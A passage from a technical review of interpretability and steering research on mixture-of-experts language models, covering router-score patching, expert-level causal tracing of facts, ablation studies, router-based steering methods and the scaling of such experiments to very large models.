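The router scores did contain relevant information, since linear probes on them distinguished correct from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in the eight models tested. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong step above a randomly chosen correct one, and guessing gives 0.5. Patching the router scores at every layer also changed the judgments. T was positive in all nine models and larger than for random patches of the same size, although only barely in OLMoE.

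The changes in judgment, however, rarely depended on whether the donor step was correct:

| Patched activation | Layers and tokens | Models with a clearly positive D |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | one layer, last token of the step | 0 of 9 |
| Router scores | all MoE layers, whole step | 1 of 9 |
| MoE output | one layer, last token | 5 of 9 |
| Residual stream | one layer, last token | 8 of 9 |

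Results from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models show why both measures are needed. Patching the router scores throughout the model moved judgments more in GPT-OSS-120B (T = 0.43) than in GPT-OSS-20B (T = 0.30). But the larger model's judgments did not follow the donor's correctness. Its D was −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.070 in the smaller model.

Patching in router scores from unrelated problems provides further evidence that much of the movement was disruption. In eight of the nine models, these patches produced a larger T than patches from the paired solution. The unrelated patches reversed 7% to 35% of verdicts, compared with 6% to 23% for the paired donor and 3% to 11% for random patches. Unrelated donors may also differ more from the receiver, so their patches may have been larger.

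The residual-stream result also has limits. A patch there replaces the combined result of attention, experts and all earlier layers, so it can carry far more information than router scores. Du and colleagues checked whether surface differences in wording could explain the positive D. Six of the eight models passed that check, but in OLMoE much of the effect seemed to come from surface content. The tests in the table also patched different amounts, since the all-layer router test covered the whole step and the residual test covered one token at one layer.

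The residual patches could change which experts later routers selected, so part of that effect may still have come from a change of experts. Repeating the residual test with the receiver's experts held fixed would remove this possibility. If D stayed positive, the information about correctness would be reaching the answer without a change of experts.

The router results may be weak because routing mostly reflects a text's subject. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between routing patterns, with zero meaning identical. Adding a prefix that makes a model refuse changed this measure by only 0.035 for coding requests and 0.010 for translation requests. Requests with different intentions but matched topics differed by 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for randomly paired requests. A model could therefore change its behaviour considerably while using mostly the same experts.

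### Tracing a fact to one expert

Patching a whole MoE block can restore a fact without showing which expert mattered, because the block sums its experts' outputs. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) broke this sum into parts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They gave a model prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and compared its scores for the true answer and a false one. Adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name weakened the model's preference for the true answer.

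Next, they copied activations from the clean run into the noised run. The rescue is the resulting increase in the score for the true answer minus the false one. For a single expert e, they added

δₑ = cₑ(clean) − cₑ(noised)

to the block's output at the last token, where cₑ is the expert's weighted contribution in each run. They calculated cₑ by removing the expert's output without bringing in a replacement or changing the other gate weights.

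Routing is fixed within each run but can differ between the clean and noised runs. If the clean run selects an expert and the noised run does not, cₑ(noised) is zero, and the patch adds the expert's entire clean contribution. The rescue can therefore include the effect of reversing a routing change as well as that of giving the expert a better input.

To avoid choosing an expert that happened to fit the test cases, Lu and colleagues used 128 facts to select one layer and one frequently active expert in each model, then tested that choice on another 128. Specificity is the expert's rescue minus the average rescue from other active experts in the same layer.

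| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue from the whole MoE block | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Selected expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue from that expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Specificity | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert provided about half of the block's rescue. A patch from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the expert's contribution was specific to each fact. But the patch never made the true answer the model's top prediction, and the other experts still mattered.

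A large gate weight or a large patch could make an expert look special. Lu and colleagues therefore compared expert 69 with active experts that had similar gate weights, and its specificity was 0.46. When they also scaled the patches to the same length, its specificity fell to 0.19. Some of the expert's advantage remained after both controls, but patch length accounted for more than half of the advantage measured in the first comparison.

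Mixtral's results were different. The selected expert did worse on average than the other active expert, but the pair the router chose did 0.30 better than random pairs from the same layer. A study that patched only whole blocks would have found a positive result in both models and missed this difference. The reason for the difference remains unknown because the two models differ in training, tokenizer and number of experts.

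### What single experts do

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that many experts have narrow roles that can be described briefly. They collected the passages in which an expert contributed most to the residual stream, measured as gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. One language model wrote a one-sentence description from these passages, and another used it to distinguish new examples of that expert's activity from examples of other experts' activity. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

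One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. Another, in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts usually specialise in specific tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in individual tokens.

To test the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, each sentence containing a word that the expert should help predict. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the score for that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but the test calculates each expert's direct contribution to the score without changing the model, so it does not show what would happen if the expert were absent.

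Experiments that remove experts have shown weaker specialisation. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) removed one expert that Qwen3-30B-A3B had selected for text about religion. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.62 to +0.04 points) included zero. The other experts may compensate for a single missing one.

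Removing larger groups did not reveal clear modules either. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) chose the 16 experts most associated with each ability before measuring the effect of removing them. They counted a group as a module only if removing it harmed that ability at least three times as much as any other. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test. However, they removed the experts before the router made its selection, so a small effect may only mean that other experts were good substitutes.

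These findings are compatible because a description can capture what an expert contributes to a narrow task even when other experts can do enough of the same work to mask the effect of removing it.

### Steering by raising and lowering router scores

Instead of adding a vector to the stream, a researcher can steer an MoE model by changing its choice of experts. SteerMoE, a method by Fayyaz and colleagues (2026), does this by promoting some experts and suppressing others. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, write the operation as follows, with zᵢ as expert i's router score and ε as a small positive number:

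sᵢ = log softmax(z)ᵢ

to activate expert i:  sᵢ ← max(s) + ε

to deactivate expert i:  sᵢ ← min(s) − ε

The model then applies softmax again, selects the top k experts and rescales their weights to add up to one. Suppose experts A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, k is 2, and ε is close to zero:

| Edit | Selected | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 0.625, 0.375 |
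| Activate D | D, A | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Deactivate A | B, C | 0.67, 0.33 |

Activation brings expert D into use and gives it at least as much weight as the expert the router scored highest. Deactivation is usually milder, because it removes one expert and the router still selects the rest.

#### Ties between activated experts

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a problem with forcing several experts at once. If every forced expert receives the same maximum score, more experts may tie than the k that the router can select. This would have caused an error in their vLLM implementation, so they added a tiny random number to each forced expert's score to break the ties. As a result, the model may still leave out some of the experts they meant to activate. Wang and colleagues instead activate at most k experts per layer.

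On a sharded model, all ranks that calculate a token's routing need the same random numbers, as with any random edit. The scores should also stay in FP32 until the model has selected its experts. The random numbers are typically no larger than about 0.001, but BF16 values between 4 and 8 are 0.03 apart, so rounding scores in that range to BF16 would restore the ties.

Bandarkar and colleagues also used a gentler edit, which adds half the standard deviation of a token's router scores to each chosen expert's score. They promoted experts that a model used more often for English maths or medicine than for general English text, and did so while the model answered in other languages. After tuning the settings for each of three models, they raised average maths accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points and medical accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0. The edits worked only in the middle layers and with 2 to 23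 experts, and suppressing experts never improved accuracy.

#### Shortening a model's reasoning

Wang and colleagues used the operator to stop models from repeatedly checking answers they had already found. They had a language model label each sentence of a model's reasoning with one of six roles, such as planning, execution or reflection, and identified experts that were more active in each role. Suppressing planning experts cut generated tokens by a median of 30.4% across four models and four benchmarks, and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppressing randomly chosen experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases.

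An expert's association with a role did not predict the effect of suppressing it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing reflection experts made the reasoning 5% longer, even though they seemed the obvious target for reducing repeated checks. Suppressing execution experts made it 52% longer, while suppressing planning experts made it 22% shorter. Wang and colleagues explain the shortening by noting that each new round of checking begins with a plan. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, suppressing planning experts only after the first answer shortened the reasoning as much as suppressing them throughout.

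Router probes would not have revealed this. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a probe on the router scores of nine layers identified the six roles as well as a probe on the residual stream (F1 scores of 0.659 and 0.658, respectively). As in RouteVerify, a successful probe of the router did not show what editing the router would do.

#### Separating the expert from its weight

Adding to an expert's router score also changes the gate weights, which makes the results harder to interpret. Athmaram and colleagues added 8 to the router score of one expert in each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The highest-ranked expert normally has a gate weight of about 0.42, but their edit raised the chosen expert's weight to about 0.96. The other seven active experts shared the remaining 0.04, so they contributed very little to the layer's output.

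To separate the choice of expert from its weight, Athmaram and colleagues also forced the model to use experts associated with religion at lower weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42 (0.55 after the model rescaled the weights), the probability of religious words was 3.45 times its normal level. At 0.125 (0.27 after rescaling), an equal share for each of eight experts, it was 0.95 times the normal level, so the effect disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability at any weight. The choice of expert therefore determined the direction of the effect and the weight determined its size.

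Different models also need different edits. Qwen3 rescales its selected gate weights to add up to one, but OLMoE does not. The same edit raised OLMoE's total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98 and failed to make the model write digits. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total weight at its normal level, digits rose from 4% to 28% of the output. Without that correction, they might have concluded that OLMoE's experts do not influence the output's format.

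Generated text also complicates these experiments, because each new token becomes part of the input. In Qwen3, forcing the experts normally used for a colon in clock times raised the share of digits from 9% to 79%. Applying the edit to only the first four tokens still raised it to 60%, since each digit makes another more likely. By contrast, forcing the religion experts raised the probability of religious words from 0.1% to 0.8% but barely changed the text. Measuring the next token's probability on fixed text separates the edit's direct effect from this feedback.

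Fayyaz and colleagues reported that SteerMoE can also change how safely and faithfully a model responds. Such edits can damage unrelated abilities. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues on six models, SteerMoE lowered average accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 77.8% to 64.5%.

### Experiments on the largest models

Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones that motivate the work. The table gives the largest model in each study that intervened on activations or routing, with DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

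| Study | Largest model | Total parameters | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 128 | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 128 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Lu and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Phi-3.5-MoE | 42 billion | 16 | 2 |
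| Athmaram and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 128 | 8 |
| For comparison | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 256 | 8 |

Limited computing resources are a common reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues did not have enough to test larger models, and Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 because of limits on GPU memory and compute.

Some projects have intervened on models with more than 600 billion parameters. In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, by intervening on its experts. To see which experts a prompt uses, they added up each expert's activation over all the prompt's tokens and displayed the totals as a map with one row per layer. Goodfire has steered Kimi K2 Thinking. The UK AI Security Institute has used lie-detection probes on models of this size, but the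 probes only read activations. These projects show that such work is technically possible, but they do not establish how much of a patch's effect comes from rerouting.

Results from smaller models may not carry over to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is older and much smaller, but it also combines many small experts with shared ones. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted religion experts in it, religious words were only 0.2 times as probable as when they promoted random experts, compared with 7.1 times in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suspect that no single expert in this design has enough influence over a concept. If so, steering DeepSeek-V3 might require changing many experts at once, but a difference between two models with different training is weak evidence for this explanation.

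According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first several layers of that model use hash routing, which chooses experts from the token's identity with a fixed formula. A residual-stream patch cannot change the experts in those layers, so free and fixed routing select the same ones. In the landmark example, the vector for "Eiffel Tower" would go to the experts assigned to the last token of "Colosseum" even under free routing. Patches between prompts with different tokens can therefore create unfamiliar combinations of vector and expert under either method.

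DeepSeek-V4 also drops the limit on how many nodes a token's experts can occupy, which removes one obstacle to forcing a particular expert. It replaces the router's sigmoid with the square root of a function that has no upper bound, so scores can exceed 1. Raising a score can therefore overcome a selection bias that would have blocked the same edit in DeepSeek-V3.

Comparing free and fixed routing on DeepSeek-V3 would only double the number of patched runs. For the residual-stream sweep estimated earlier, 32 of Frontier's GPUs could do the arithmetic in about two minutes. The software is harder, because the experiment needs a router hook that works across several machines.
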